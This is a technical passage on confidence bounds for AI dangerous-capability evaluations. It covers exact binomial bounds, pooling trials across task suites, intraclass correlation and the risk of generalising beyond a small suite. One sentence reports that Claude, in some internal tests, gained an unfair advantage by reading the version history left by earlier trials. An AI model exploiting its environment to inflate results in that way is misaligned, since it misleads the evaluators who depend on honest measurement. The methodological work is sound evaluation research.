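*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) makes a similar recommendation based on different simulations. It accompanies evalstats, a Python package that selects a statistical method automatically from the type and amount of data. Arawjo compared methods on artificial data, including difficult cases such as data with a large excess of zeros, and on small subsets of large real benchmarks. Simulations of a single sample used 2,000 replicates. Arawjo recorded each method's average and worst coverage, and a score that penalises both wide intervals and misses. For one success rate estimated from 15 to 100 items, the package defaults to the Wilson interval. Bootstrap intervals had less than their nominal coverage in nearly all conditions, and Arawjo strongly advises against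 them below 100 items.

Below 15 items, evalstats reports no statistics. Arawjo chose this limit for two reasons. In the simulations, it was hardest to control false positives without losing the ability to detect real differences at around that size. Also, a technique for correcting AI judges' scores performs poorly when only a few items have human labels. Under this rule, none of AISI's results from ten or twelve attempts would get an interval.

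The limit makes sense for a general-purpose package, which has to handle ratings and continuous scores as well as pass/fail results, and whose users may not know when a method breaks down. But it isn't a good reason to leave out the bound on a single task. Neither of Arawjo's two reasons applies to the exact bound, which holds for any number of trials. Ten failures rule out a success rate of 30% at the 95% level, and without the bound readers would have to guess how much ten failures mean. Arawjo's items are also separate test questions, usually with one run each, whereas AISI's attempts are repeated trials at a single task. The package has intervals for repeated runs too, but they haven't been validated yet.

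### Is the exact bound too wide?

Bowyer and colleagues are right that the exact method is more cautious than its stated confidence level. With ten trials and a trigger of 30%, it clears a model whose true success rate is 30% only 2.8% of the time, although 5% is permitted. This extra caution also means that it clears fewer harmless models, which can lead to unnecessary safeguards or a delayed release.

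At this trigger, though, switching methods would gain nothing. Every method in the table except the normal approximation clears a model after no successes but not after one. Because the number of successes is a whole number, the evaluator has no option between clearing a model after no successes, with an error rate of 2.8%, and clearing it after at most one, with an error rate of 15%. The unused 2.2 percentage points result from running ten trials.

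The choice of method changes the result only when the trigger falls between the methods' bounds, which after ten failures range from 17% to 26%. If the trigger is 22%, the model clears under the Wilson, mid-P and Jeffreys bounds, which are below the trigger, but not under the exact and uniform-prior bounds, which are above it. A model with a true success rate of 22% fails all ten trials in 8.3% of tests, so a developer using any of the first three methods would wrongly clear such a model more often than the 5% it had promised.

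That result is consistent with the simulations. Bowyer and colleagues averaged over success rates spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and an interval can be right 95% of the time on average but less often at particular rates. The developer has promised not to clear models at or above the trigger, and those right at it are the most likely to be cleared by mistake. The trigger is a single rate, so good coverage at 70% doesn't make up for poor coverage at 22%. The simulations also counted misses at both ends of a two-sided interval, but only one end matters when a developer clears a model.

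Bowyer and colleagues repeated their tests with true rates concentrated near the top or the bottom of the range, where a uniform prior is a poor description. They found that Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the normal approximation, and often did better. That isn't much reassurance for a safety claim, because they advise against using the normal approximation.

The uniform-prior bound has a further oddity. After x successes in n trials, it equals the exact bound for x successes in n + 1 trials. In other words, the prior contributes one imaginary failure. After ten failures the bound is 24%, the same as the exact bound after eleven. An outside reviewer could fairly ask why a developer should get credit for a failure that never happened. A developer could defend a prior based on real evidence, such as the results of a weaker model on the same task, but the uniform prior is popular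 precisely because it doesn't require any. (Hierarchical Bayesian models, which learn a prior from other tasks, belong with the question of tasks outside the suite.)

With a trigger of 22%, the exact method needs 13 consecutive failures, while mid-P needs 10. AISI puts the price of a full run on The Last Ones at roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.6, so the three extra runs would cost about $255, a small price for an error limit that holds at every success rate. A developer that can't afford them could use the exact method with a permitted error of 10% and say so, so that readers know what risk of error they are accepting. The bound after ten failures would then be 21%, the same as with mid-P.

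All of this applies to decisions that depend on a trigger. If the goal is to describe a model's performance or plot many models on one chart, no single success rate has special importance, so average coverage is a reasonable standard. Wilson or a uniform prior is then a good choice, and the narrower intervals are an advantage.

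## Bound the average over the tasks in the suite

A trigger set on the fixed-suite average needs one bound for all the tasks together. Pooling the results can provide it. This means adding up the successes and the trials across all tasks and putting the two totals into the exact formula for a single task. For practical purposes, pooling gives a valid upper bound on the average if every task has the same number of trials and the trials are independent. This is true even though the formula assumes that every trial has the same success rate, which is false for almost any real suite.

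### When no trial succeeds

Suppose a suite has m tasks with success rates p_1 to p_m, and the evaluator runs n trials at each. The chance that every trial fails is

P(no success) = (1 − p_1)^n · (1 − p_2)^n · … · (1 − p_m)^n.

The inequality of arithmetic and geometric means states that the product of m non-negative numbers is at most their average raised to the power m. The average of the failure rates 1 − p_i is 1 − p̄, where p̄ is the fixed-suite average. So the product of the failure rates is at most (1 − p̄)^m, and raising both sides to the power n gives

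P(no success) ≤ (1 − p̄)^(mn).

The right-hand side is the chance of no successes in mn trials at a single task with success rate p̄, so differences between tasks can only make that outcome less likely. If p̄ is at least 1 − 0.05^(1/(mn)), the chance of no successes is at most 5%, so the pooled exact bound holds.

With ten tasks, ten trials each and no successes, the upper bound on the average success rate is just under 3%. Averaging the ten separate bounds would give 26%, which is far too cautious. If all ten tasks had a 26% success rate, the chance of 100 failures would be about one in ten trillion.

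A task can have a success rate well above 3% even when the upper bound on the average is 3%. If the model succeeds 25% of the time on one task and never on the other nine, the average is 2.5%, and all 100 trials will fail in 5.6% of tests. The upper bound for any single task is still 26%.

The 26% bound also applies to the highest rate in the suite, and it needs no correction for looking at ten tasks. Whichever task has the highest rate, its own bound is too low in at most 5% of tests, and the largest of the ten bounds is at least as high as that task's bound. Lower bounds do need a correction, because ten tasks give ten chances of a false alarm. An evaluator can report upper bounds on both the average and the highest rate. If Google did make 75 attempts at each of its 13 newer cyber challenges, the average success rate is below 0.3% and the highest is below 3.9%.

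### When some trials succeed

Suppose the trigger is an average of 30%. With 100 trials, the pooled bound is below 30% if the model succeeds 22 times or fewer. If all ten tasks have a rate of 30%, this will happen in 4.8% of tests, and the evaluator will wrongly clear the model each time. A model that always solves three tasks and never solves the other seven has the same average, but it gets 30 successes in every test, so the evaluator will never clear it.

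Most suites fall between these extremes. Tang and Tang (2019), in *The Poisson binomial distribution*, give the variance of the total for N independent trials with different rates:

Var(total) = N · p̄(1 − p̄) − Σ (p_j − p̄)²,

where the sum runs over all N trials. The first term is the binomial variance, and differences between the rates can only reduce it. A binomial count is what the evaluator would get by picking a task at random for each trial. Running every task exactly n times removes the luck of the pick.

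In the earlier example, a model has success rates of 90%, 60%, 10%, 5% and 0% on five tasks. With ten trials per task, the total number of successes has a standard deviation of 2.2, while the binomial formula gives 3.3. The pooled interval is therefore about one and a half times as wide as it needs to be.

Despite this extra width, the evaluator is at least as likely to clear a harmless model as if all the tasks had equal rates. If the true average is 20% and the rates are equal, the count is 22 or lower in 74% of tests. If the model always solves two tasks and never solves the other eight, the count is always 20 and the evaluator always clears the model. However, the extra width prevents the evaluator from using a cut-off higher than 22, even though a higher one would be safe for a suite as uneven as that.

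### Hoeffding's theorem and its exceptions

An exact bound depends on the tail of the distribution, so showing that the variance is smaller doesn't prove that the bound is valid. *On the Distribution of the Number of Successes in Independent Trials* (Hoeffding, 1956) supplies most of the proof. It shows that the total is least likely to fall within any range that includes the expected number of successes when all the rates are equal. It also shows that the chance of k or fewer successes is no higher than in the equal-rate case, provided that k is at least one below the expected number. In the example above, k is 22 and the expected number at the trigger is 30, so the condition holds.

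The condition can fail when k is within one success of the expected number. Mattner and Tasto (2014) show in *Confidence intervals for average success probabilities* that, at any confidence level of 75% or more, the exact one-sided upper bound needs no change unless exactly one trial fails. After 99 successes in 100 trials, the 95% upper bound is 99.949% and should be 99.950%. Likewise, the lower bound needs a change only after exactly one success. In 100 trials, it is then 0.0513% and should be 0.0500%. Without these changes, a nominal 95% bound still has a true confidence level of at least 94.87%. Two-sided exact intervals need no change at confidence levels of 50% or more.

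A thousandth of a percentage point will not affect any real decision, but Mattner and Tasto list papers in which several researchers wrongly called the one-sided bounds valid without exception. They trace the error to an unclear remark in Hoeffding's paper.

They also prove that the corrected bound is the best possible among rules that use only the total count and whose bound never decreases as that count increases. *Simple Buehler-optimal confidence intervals on the average success probability* (Bancal and Sekatski, 2022) extends the result with a compact formula for every confidence level. Hoeffding's general-purpose 1963 inequality is also valid for unequal rates, but when all 100 trials fail, it gives an upper bound of 12% instead of 3%.

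The best possible bound based on the total alone is usually too wide because the total can't rule out that all the tasks have the same success rate, in which case the width is necessary. A narrower bound requires the separate results for each task.

### Using each task's results

The simplest way is to estimate the variance within each task and average it. If p̂_i is the observed success rate at task i, the standard error of the suite average is the square root of

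[mean of p̂_i(1 − p̂_i)] · n/(n − 1) / (mn).

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, used this variance to check the pooled interval on real data. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems, with two different prompts. For the fixed set of problems, the pooled interval was typically 1.96 times too wide. The reason was that models passed or failed all five runs on about 80% of problems, leaving little variation between runs. (For a claim about new problems, the same interval was about half as wide as it should have been.)

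This method is risky on a small suite. Suppose a model attempts five tasks ten times each and succeeds 9, 6, 1, 0 and 0 times. The pooled exact upper bound on the average is 44%, while a normal approximation with the formula above gives 39%. The 39% bound may be too low, because the two tasks with no successes add nothing to the estimated variance, even though a task with a 5% success rate would fail ten times in a row 60% of the time.

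Evaluators can get some of the benefit and keep the guarantee by separating easy tasks before the test, perhaps using results from a weaker model. Suppose they set aside one task of ten, allow its success rate to be anything up to 100%, and pool the other nine. If the model then solves the easy task in all ten trials and never solves the others, the bound on the average is (100% + 9 × 3.3%)/10, or 13%, compared with 16% from pooling all 100 trials. Choosing the split after seeing the results would invalidate the bound.

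### Ye's method for fixed benchmarks

*Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) uses all the task results without such a split. The method starts with the share of tasks that have at least one success, the share with at least two, and so on. It then tests every possible distribution of success rates across the tasks. Each candidate implies an expected value for each share, and a variance calculated with the tasks held fixed. The method rejects a candidate if any observed share is too far from its expected value, given that variance. The interval for the average runs from the lowest to the highest average among the remaining candidates.

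Ye proves that a 95% interval has at least 95% coverage for any number of tasks, any number of trials and any set of rates. The guarantee also holds simultaneously for other quantities, such as the share of tasks that the model solves at least half the time, even if the evaluator chooses those quantities after seeing the data. It requires independent trials and the same number of trials for each task.

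That generality makes the bound much looser on a small suite. After 100 failures on ten tasks, the method's standard margin would give an upper limit of about 20% or more on the average, compared with 3% from pooling. The pooled exact bound is the better choice for a single bound on the average of a dozen tasks.

Ye's simulations used much larger sets, with 250 to 4,000 problems and 32 to 512 trials per problem. The main target was roughly the share of problems a model can solve at all. A problem counted in full if its success rate was at least a chosen level (1%, 2% or 5%), and proportionally less if the rate was lower. The table gives the median width of Ye's intervals divided by the width of a competing method's, so a number below 1 means Ye's were narrower.

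| Rival method | 32 trials | 128 trials | 512 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage band, simulated data | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| AMARI, simulated data | 1.31 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| AMARI, real model answers | 1.41 | 1.29 | not run |

The two-stage band has the same kind of guarantee but first estimates the variances from the data. AMARI's guarantee is only approximate, holds for large samples, and covers one quantity at a time. Before the main comparisons, Ye decided to claim narrower intervals only if the median ratio was 0.90 or less at both 128 and 512 trials. The comparison with AMARI did not meet this threshold at 128 trials, so Ye presents the guarantee, rather than the width, as the main contribution.

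The simulations also included a common bootstrap, which computes the target from each problem's observed success rate and resamples the problems. Its coverage was clearly below 95% in 41 of the 135 simulated cases. These results are good evidence against using it for the share of solvable problems. With 32 trials, a problem with a 1% success rate produces no successes 72% of the time, and the bootstrap then counts it as unsolvable.

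The figure of 41 in 135 is not evidence against bootstrap intervals for the plain average, which Ye did not simulate. The observed average has no such bias, but bootstrapping it has other problems. Resampling whole tasks gives an interval for the population average instead of the average over this suite, and resampling trials within each task can still give an interval of zero width.

### Unequal trial numbers and weights

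If tasks have different numbers of trials, the pooled bound applies to an average that weights each task by its number of trials. Suppose an evaluator runs ten trials on each of nine tasks but only two on a tenth, because that task takes days. If all 92 trials fail, the pooled bound is 3.2%, but the long task has only a fifth of the weight of each of the others.

For the equally weighted average, the evaluator has to find the highest average at which 92 failures would still have a 5% chance. That average is 7.8%, from a success rate of 78% on the long task and 0% on the rest, and it is more than twice the pooled bound. This calculation applies only when every trial fails. To allow for successes, the evaluator can decide in advance to count only the first two trials at every task, but that discards most of the data, and even 20 failures in 20 trials would give a bound of 14%. Ye lists unequal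 trial numbers as an open problem for the newer method.

Unequal weights cause the same problem. If one task in ten represents half the risk and every task has ten trials, 100 failures bound the weighted average at 13% rather than 3%. Allocating trials in proportion to the weights fixes this. With 45 trials on the important task and 5 on each of the other nine, the pooled average equals the weighted average, and 90 failures give a bound of 3.3%.

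### When trials share a cause

All these bounds require independent trials, but the pooled bound doesn't require a task's success rate to stay constant, because Mattner and Tasto's result allows each trial to have its own rate. If a provider changes its servers halfway through a test, the pooled bound still covers the average over the conditions the trials ran in, though that may not be the average the evaluator wanted.

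Caching is more serious. If a provider stores the model's first response to each task and returns it nine more times, 100 failures contain only ten independent outcomes, and the bound rises from 3% to 26%. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that caching would violate their assumptions and that they did not check for it.

A fault that affects every trial can make the test worthless. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a misconfigured network makes every task in the suite impossible. Then even a model that would otherwise solve every task has at least a 10% chance of failing all 100 trials, so no upper bound below 100% can have 95% confidence unless the evaluator rules out the fault by other means.

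Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* warns that when a frontier model fails every one of many trials, the task is usually broken. This is a problem for dangerous-capability tests, where developers hope to see no successes. Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution for each task to prove that the task is solvable and that the grader accepts a correct answer. On CORE-Bench, one of its models first scored 42%, partly because the grader rejected answers such as 96.12 when the expected answer was 96.124991. After researchers fixed the faults and gave the model a less restrictive set-up, it scored 95%.

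If the evaluator finds that one task is broken after 100 failures across ten tasks, they can still bound the average success rate on the other nine at 3.3%. The bound on the average over all ten is 13%, because the broken task could have any success rate up to 100% once repaired.

Shared causes can also raise the score. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by earlier trials. Starting each trial in a clean environment prevents this, but the trials still share hardware limits. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a gap of 6 percentage points between the most and least generous computing set-ups on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of coding tasks. Running more trials on one set-up would narrow the interval without moving it closer to the result on the other.

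## Extend the claim to tasks outside the suite

An evaluator who repeats a task learns more about that task but very little about any other. If the only way into a certain server is a technique the model can't use, for example, the model will fail ten trials out of ten for the same reason. The evaluator can then be fairly sure that the model rarely breaks into this server, but has still tested it on only one server.

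A claim about the population average has to account for chance in which tasks ended up in the suite. The usual approach treats the suite as a random sample from a wider set of tasks. Real suites are seldom random samples, and this invalidates some claims.

### Two sources of variance

Suppose an evaluator draws m tasks at random from a wider set and runs n trials on each. Let μ be the population average, the mean success rate over the wider set. The between-task variance, σ_b², measures how much the success rate p differs from task to task. The within-task variance, w, is the mean of p(1 − p) over the set, and it measures how unpredictable a single trial is when the task is known.

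At a task with success rate p, the observed rate over n trials has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, which averages w/n over the wider set. The true rate also depends on which task the evaluator happened to draw, and this adds σ_b². Averaging over m independent tasks divides the total by m:

Var(suite average) = (σ_b² + w/n) / m.

Running more trials per task reduces only the w/n term, whereas adding tasks reduces every term. With unlimited trials on ten tasks, the evaluator would know those ten success rates exactly but would still have only ten tasks to generalise from.

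Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, also derive the formula by counting pairs of trials. A single outcome has a variance of σ_b² + w. Two trials at the same randomly drawn task have a covariance of σ_b², because they share whatever makes the task easy or hard. Trials at different tasks have no covariance. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the correlation between two trials at the same task, which is the *intraclass correlation*:

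ρ = σ_b² / (σ_b² + w).

ρ is also the share of the variance in single-trial outcomes that comes from differences between tasks. It is 0 if every task has the same success rate, and 1 if the model always solves some tasks and never solves the rest.

For pass/fail outcomes, σ_b² + w equals μ(1 − μ), so the variance becomes

Var(suite average) = μ(1 − μ)/(mn) · [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

The part before the bracket is the binomial variance for mn independent trials. The bracket is the *design effect*, the factor by which clustering inflates that variance. Dividing mn by the design effect gives the *effective number of trials*, the number of independent trials that would estimate the population average equally precisely. This number can't exceed m/ρ, however many trials the evaluator runs on each task.

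In an illustrative population from Milletarì and Kundu, the model has a 20% success rate on three quarters of the tasks and 80% on the rest. The average success rate is 35% and ρ is about 0.3. With ten tasks and ten trials each, the design effect is 3.7, so the 100 trials provide as much information as 27 independent trials. The standard error is 9 percentage points, compared with 5 from the binomial formula.

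They also simulated 20 tasks with success rates spread evenly between 0% and 100%. With 20 trials per task, treating all 400 trials as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 points, but the correct calculation gave 7.3. The standard error that assumed independence kept falling as they added trials, up to 100 per task, even though the number of tasks stayed at 20.

### One data set, three intervals

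Suppose a model attempts ten tasks ten times each, and it always solves two of them and never solves the other eight. It has 20 successes in 100 trials, and the 95% interval depends heavily on how the evaluator analyzes those trials.

| Calculation | Two-sided 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Pool the trials: 20 of 100 | 13% to 29% |
| Count the tasks: 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| Keep the suite fixed and estimate run-to-run noise | 20%, with almost no width |

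For the fixed suite, pooling gives an interval that is far too wide. No task produced both a success and a failure, so the results show no run-to-run noise. There could still be some, but if the tasks' true success rates were 95% and 5%, fewer than one test in a hundred would produce no mixed results, and even at those rates the standard error would be only about 2 points.

The pooled interval is much too narrow for the population average. The estimate of ρ is 1, so the design effect is 10 and the effective number of trials is 10, one per task, which makes the data equivalent to two successes in ten independent trials.

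Whether the evaluator pools trials or counts tasks can decide whether a model passes. With a trigger of 30%, the model passes if the one-sided upper bound comes from pooling (28%) but not if it comes from counting tasks (51%). Suppose the model always solves 30% of the tasks in the wider set and never solves the others, which puts it exactly at the trigger. It will pass under the pooled rule whenever a suite of ten contains two or fewer of the solvable tasks. That happens in 38% of tests, although the evaluator has promised at most 5%.

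### How strongly trials cluster in practice

Zhou and colleagues measured ρ when they tested 16 models on programming problems. On March 22, 2026, they collected the 100 newest free problems on LeetCode, a website for practising programming, and later dropped one because a batch of requests returned nothing. The site judged 15,840 programs. Zhou and colleagues left two models out of the summary figures because their settings differed.

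With the more detailed of the two prompts, ρ ranged from 0.59 to 0.95 across the other 14 models, with a median of 0.744. At the median, five runs give a design effect of about 4, so the pooled intervals were only about half as wide as a claim about new problems requires. For GPT-4.1, which passed about 60% of its runs, the pooled 95% interval was 8.6 points wide. It should have been 18.2 points wide for new problems and 4.1 points wide for the 99 problems in the suite. In simulations based on three of the models, the pooled "95%" interval contained the population average only 60% to 72% of the time.

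Zhou and colleagues used intervals that allowed for clustering and could not distinguish the two entries in 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on their leaderboard, including the pairs within the top three.

They also calculated how much repetition can improve precision. Going from one run per problem to infinitely many reduces the variance by a factor of 1 + w/σ_b², which equals 1/ρ. Across models, this factor had a median of 1.34 and ranged from 1.05 to 1.71. Unlimited repetition would therefore narrow the interval by 14% for the median model and 23% for the model that gained most. An engineering blog post from the job-search company Indeed gives an equivalent limit, that repetition can't shrink the interval below √ρ times its single-run width.

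This might suggest running each task once and spending everything else on new tasks. That would be right if tasks were free. If a new task costs c_task and a trial costs c_trial, a suite costs m(c_task + n · c_trial), and the number of trials per task that minimises the variance for a given budget is

n* = √[(w/σ_b²) · (c_task/c_trial)].

Zhou and colleagues put w/σ_b² at 0.28, so n* is 0.53 times the square root of the cost ratio. A second run becomes worthwhile once a problem costs more than about 3.5 runs, and their five runs were optimal if a problem cost as much as about 88 runs. The exact number of runs matters little. If problems cost ten times that 88-run figure, sticking to five runs would widen the interval by 1.3%, and if they cost a tenth of it, by 9%. Dangerous-capability tasks are expensive to build, but their trials are expensive too. If a task cost $10,000 and a run cost $85,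 roughly AISI's price for one of its cyber ranges, the formula would suggest about six trials.

They think the better reason to repeat runs is that nobody can estimate ρ from one run per task, and they recommend a pilot with two or three runs per task. Such a pilot on half of their problems estimated ρ on the other half with an average error of about 0.1, mostly because of how the problems were split. That was with 50 problems, and a pilot on ten tasks would be much less reliable.

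These results come from one benchmark at a temperature of 0.3, which makes output less random than the 0.6 to 1.0 common in work on repeated attempts. A higher temperature could increase w and lower ρ. Few of the problems were of middling difficulty. Each run produced a single program, whereas a model in a dangerous-capability test usually takes many steps and uses tools. Zhou and colleagues write that such settings need separate treatment.

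Some studies have measured ρ for agents. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran models 64 times per question on two question sets. On GAIA, where questions can require several steps and tools, ρ ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 across two models and three difficulty levels. On 50 questions from FRAMES, which requires combining facts from several documents, it ranged from 0.50 to 0.74 across eight models. *ClawsBench* (2026), a test of office-work agents in simulated workspaces, reports a ρ of 0.48 from a pilot.

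The lowest value, 0.30, came from GPT-4o on the 26 hardest GAIA questions, where it succeeded in 6.6% of trials. This is the closest case to a dangerous-capability suite that a model nearly always fails, but one model's results on 26 questions are weak evidence for using 0.30 elsewhere.

An evaluator estimating ρ from few trials should calculate σ_b² as the variance of the observed task rates minus w/n, the part due to run-to-run noise. Mustahsan and colleagues omit this subtraction from their formula, which probably explains why their estimate for those hard questions fell from 0.43 with two trials to 0.30 with 64. They also give the pooled formula for the standard error of a score. For GPT-5 on FRAMES, that formula would have produced a margin of ±1.5 points, but their published interval has a margin of ±8.5, consistent with a calculation from question averages.

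### A hundred failures

When every trial fails, the results contain no information about ρ, so the bound on the population average depends almost entirely on the evaluator's assumption about it. For example, 100 failures on ten tasks would occur 61% of the time if every task in the population had a 0.5% success rate. The same result would occur 60% of the time if the model always solved one task in twenty and never solved the rest, even though the average success rate would then be 5%, ten times higher.

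The table shows the 95% upper bound for several values of ρ. The middle column of bounds uses the effective number of trials as n in 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the formula for a run of failures. The last column assumes that success rates across tasks follow a beta distribution with the given ρ.

| ρ | Where the value comes from | Effective trials | Upper bound | Upper bound, beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All tasks share one rate | 100 | 3% | 3% |
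| 0.304 | GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions | 27 | 11% | 7% |
| 0.48 | *ClawsBench* pilot | 19 | 15% | 10% |
| 0.744 | Median of Zhou and colleagues | 13 | 21% | 16% |
| 1 | Each task is all-or-nothing | 10 | 26% | 26% |

At ρ = 0.744, changing the shape of the distribution can raise the bound from 16% to 21%. The highest bound comes from a population in which some tasks have a rate of zero and the others share one high rate. That bound is within a tenth of a percentage point of the effective-trials figure, so 21% is a reasonable choice for someone who trusts the value of ρ but not the beta distribution.

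The 26% bound holds for any value of ρ. A task with success rate p fails all n trials with probability (1 − p)^n, which is at most 1 − p. The chance that a randomly drawn task produces no success is therefore at most 1 − μ, and the chance that m such tasks produce none is at most (1 − μ)^m. For ten tasks, setting (1 − μ)^m equal to 5% gives μ ≈ 26%, regardless of the spread of difficulty or the number of trials per task. Without some assumption about the spread, no method can guarantee an upper bound below 26% after these results, because each task might either always succeed or always fail.

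The bound is 45% for five tasks and 18% for fifteen. The model solved none of Google's 13 newer cyber challenges, which gives a bound of 21%, even if 75 attempts at each challenge put the average success rate on those 13 below 0.3%.

### Methods for 5 to 15 tasks

Most published methods for clustered data assume more tasks than a dangerous-capability suite has. The table shows the results of four of them on the two data sets above.

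| Method | Two tasks always solved, eight never: 95% interval | No successes: 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Clustered standard error | −5% to 45% | 0% |
| Cluster bootstrap | 0% to 50% | 0% |
| Exact interval, effective trials estimated from the data | 2% to 61% | 3% |
| One result per task | 3% to 56% | 26% |

**Clustered standard errors.** Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends averaging repeated answers to each question and computing the standard error from those averages, because pooling all the answers would violate the assumption of independent draws. For questions in related groups, he adds the products of the deviations within each group to the usual variance. Treating each task as a group of trials, this formula gives a standard error of 13 percentage points for the model that solved two of the ten tasks.

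The approach works well with hundreds of questions, the case Miller had in mind. With ten tasks, the normal interval extends below zero. Replacing the multiplier of 1.96 with 2.26, from a t distribution with nine degrees of freedom, allows for the poorly estimated variance but extends the interval further below zero. If all 100 trials fail, the standard error is zero.

In the cluster bootstrap, the evaluator repeatedly draws ten tasks from the suite with replacement, keeps all the trials for each task drawn, and takes the middle 95% of the resulting averages. *ClawsBench* uses a version of this for all its intervals and describes it as conservative, but whether it is depends on the number of tasks. Indeed tested it with 100 to 400 inputs and found coverage between 94.8% and 95.8%. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026)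 simulated texts written by 5 to 50 people, where each person corresponds to a task. With about 30 texts per person, the method never reached 95% coverage, and it stayed below 90% with fewer than 20 people.

Like the ordinary bootstrap, it gives a zero-width interval when every trial fails. For small samples, Anglin adds an imaginary person with one success and one failure before resampling. This improved coverage in her simulations, where the true rate was 90% and ρ was about 0.1, but the interval is still too narrow when every trial fails and ρ is near 1. For ten tasks that failed ten times each, adding one such imaginary task gives an upper limit of about 3.5%, barely above the pooled bound.

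**Exact intervals with an effective sample size.** *Confidence intervals for proportions with small expected number of positive counts* (Graubard and Korn, 1998) adapts the exact binomial interval to health surveys, which often sample several people from the same neighbourhood. The evaluator estimates the effective number of trials, reduces it because the variance estimate comes from few clusters, and puts the result into the exact interval's beta formulas, which also work for fractions. For the model that solved two of ten tasks, the effective number is 10, the correction lowers it to 7.7, and the interval is 2% to 61%.

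Anglin's simulations support the extra correction, though she applied it to three approximate intervals rather than the exact one. With 20 people and about 30 texts each, one of the three intervals covered the true rate 93.0% of the time with the effective sample size alone and 94.7% with the correction. An interval that ignored clustering covered the true rate only about 65% of the time across the range of sample sizes.

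This method can make a safety claim look stronger than it is when every trial fails. The estimated effective number is p̂(1 − p̂) divided by the estimated variance, and in this case both are zero, so the estimate is undefined. *kg nchs* (Ward, 2019) describes software that follows the US National Center for Health Statistics and sets the effective number to the full number of observations instead. A hundred failures on ten tasks then count as 100 independent trials, and the bound is 3%. The agency's publication rules require an effective sample of at least 30, so the 2-of-10 result would be suppressed. The 100 failures would be accepted as reliable, though a statistician would also review them. An evaluator can avoid this problem by taking ρ from other evidence, as in the table of bounds above, and stating its source.

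The simplest valid method is to decide before the test to count only the first trial at each task. The counted trials are then independent, and each succeeds with probability μ because its task is a random draw. The exact binomial bound therefore applies with m in place of n.

Using only the first trial of each task gives a loose bound when results are mixed. Suppose a model succeeds 9, 6, 1, 0 and 0 times in ten trials at five tasks. The first trials will probably include one or two successes, which give upper bounds of 66% and 81% respectively. Counting every task with at least one success as solved also gives a valid upper bound, but here it would be 92%. The remaining trials are still useful for estimating the fixed-suite average and detecting rare successes.

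The simplest **hierarchical model** is the beta-binomial. It assumes that success rates follow a beta distribution across tasks and estimates the distribution's two parameters, which determine μ and ρ. Larger models add effects for the type of task, the AI model and the tools. In a hierarchical model, the estimate for each task moves towards the estimates for similar tasks, and it moves further when the task has few trials. This partial pooling lies between treating all tasks as identical and treating them as unrelated. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents AISI's Bayesian framework and software for hierarchical modelling, intended partly for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points.

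Luettgau and colleagues argue that safety thresholds need probabilistic judgements, since a score of 24.9% is no safer than one of 25.1%. A hierarchical model can give the probability that μ exceeds the trigger, but it requires a prior for the spread between tasks. After 100 failures, the conclusion depends heavily on that prior. A prior concentrated near ρ = 0 leads to conclusions like those in the first row of the table of bounds, and one concentrated near ρ = 1 leads to conclusions like those in the last row.

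NIST narrowed its intervals using mixed models that drew on results from 22 language models. Those results help to show which questions are hard. Results from older models could help in the same way on a small suite, for example by supporting a value of ρ. But they would not add tasks, so an estimate of how widely difficulty varies would still be based on only about a dozen tasks.

With 5 to 15 tasks, the bound from one result per task is the safest headline figure for a claim about the wider set. Someone can report 16% or 21% instead of 26% by justifying a value of ρ, and readers can check how much the conclusion depends on that value.

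### Tasks that come in families

Counting each task as an independent sample still overstates the evidence if the tasks resemble each other. Three challenges built around the same kind of database flaw test much the same knowledge, so a model that fails one will probably fail the others.

Miller's examples show how large the effect can be. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and allowing for shared passages tripled the standard error for an Anthropic model. MGSM has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, and allowing for this repetition almost doubled the standard error.

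The variance formula extends naturally. With F families of t tasks each and n trials per task,

Var(suite average) = σ_f²/F + σ_t²/(F · t) + w/(F · t · n),

where σ_f² is the variance between family averages and σ_t² is the variance between tasks in the same family. Suppose that 12 tasks form four families of three and that all ten trials at each task fail. Treating the 120 trials as independent gives an upper bound of 2.5%. Counting tasks gives 22%, and counting families gives 53%. If the claim extends to new kinds of task, only the 53% holds without assumptions about how similar the families are. If it covers only new tasks within the same four families, the evaluator can treat the families as fixed, and 22% is defensible provided that each family has equal weight in the claim.

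Milletarì and Kundu tested a language model on about 500 office tasks in five business settings, before and after further training. The success rate rose by 3.9 percentage points in retail and by 14.5 in banking support, with the other three settings in between. Based on their published figures, the average gain over these five settings has a standard error of about 0.5 points. For a claim about other business settings, each setting counts as one observation, so there are only five, and the standard error is about 1.7 points. Adding hundreds of tasks in the same five settings would hardly change this larger standard error.

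Task families are not always labelled. Tasks written by the same author, or run on the same simulated network, may share a quirk that helps a model or causes it to fail on all of them. An evaluator who suspects this can report the bound under each plausible grouping.

### The objection that nobody sampled the tasks

All these formulas assume random sampling, but specialists usually write or choose the tasks in a suite by hand. Miller imagines that the questions came from an unseen "super-population". Milletarì and Kundu call independent sampling a modelling assumption and warn that more attempts can't correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks. Zhou and colleagues took every eligible problem from one period, which makes their sample a census of that period, and they concede that the wider population is an idealisation.

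I.i.d. draws from an imaginary population can still describe the process that produced the suite. One benchmark paper treats its questions as a sample of similarly challenging problems that have passed the same filter. On that reading, a 26% bound covers the average over tasks that the same specialists might have written under the same instructions. It shows how far the result depends on the particular ten tasks they wrote. But it doesn't cover the tasks an attacker would face, and a larger suite from the same specialists would not change that.

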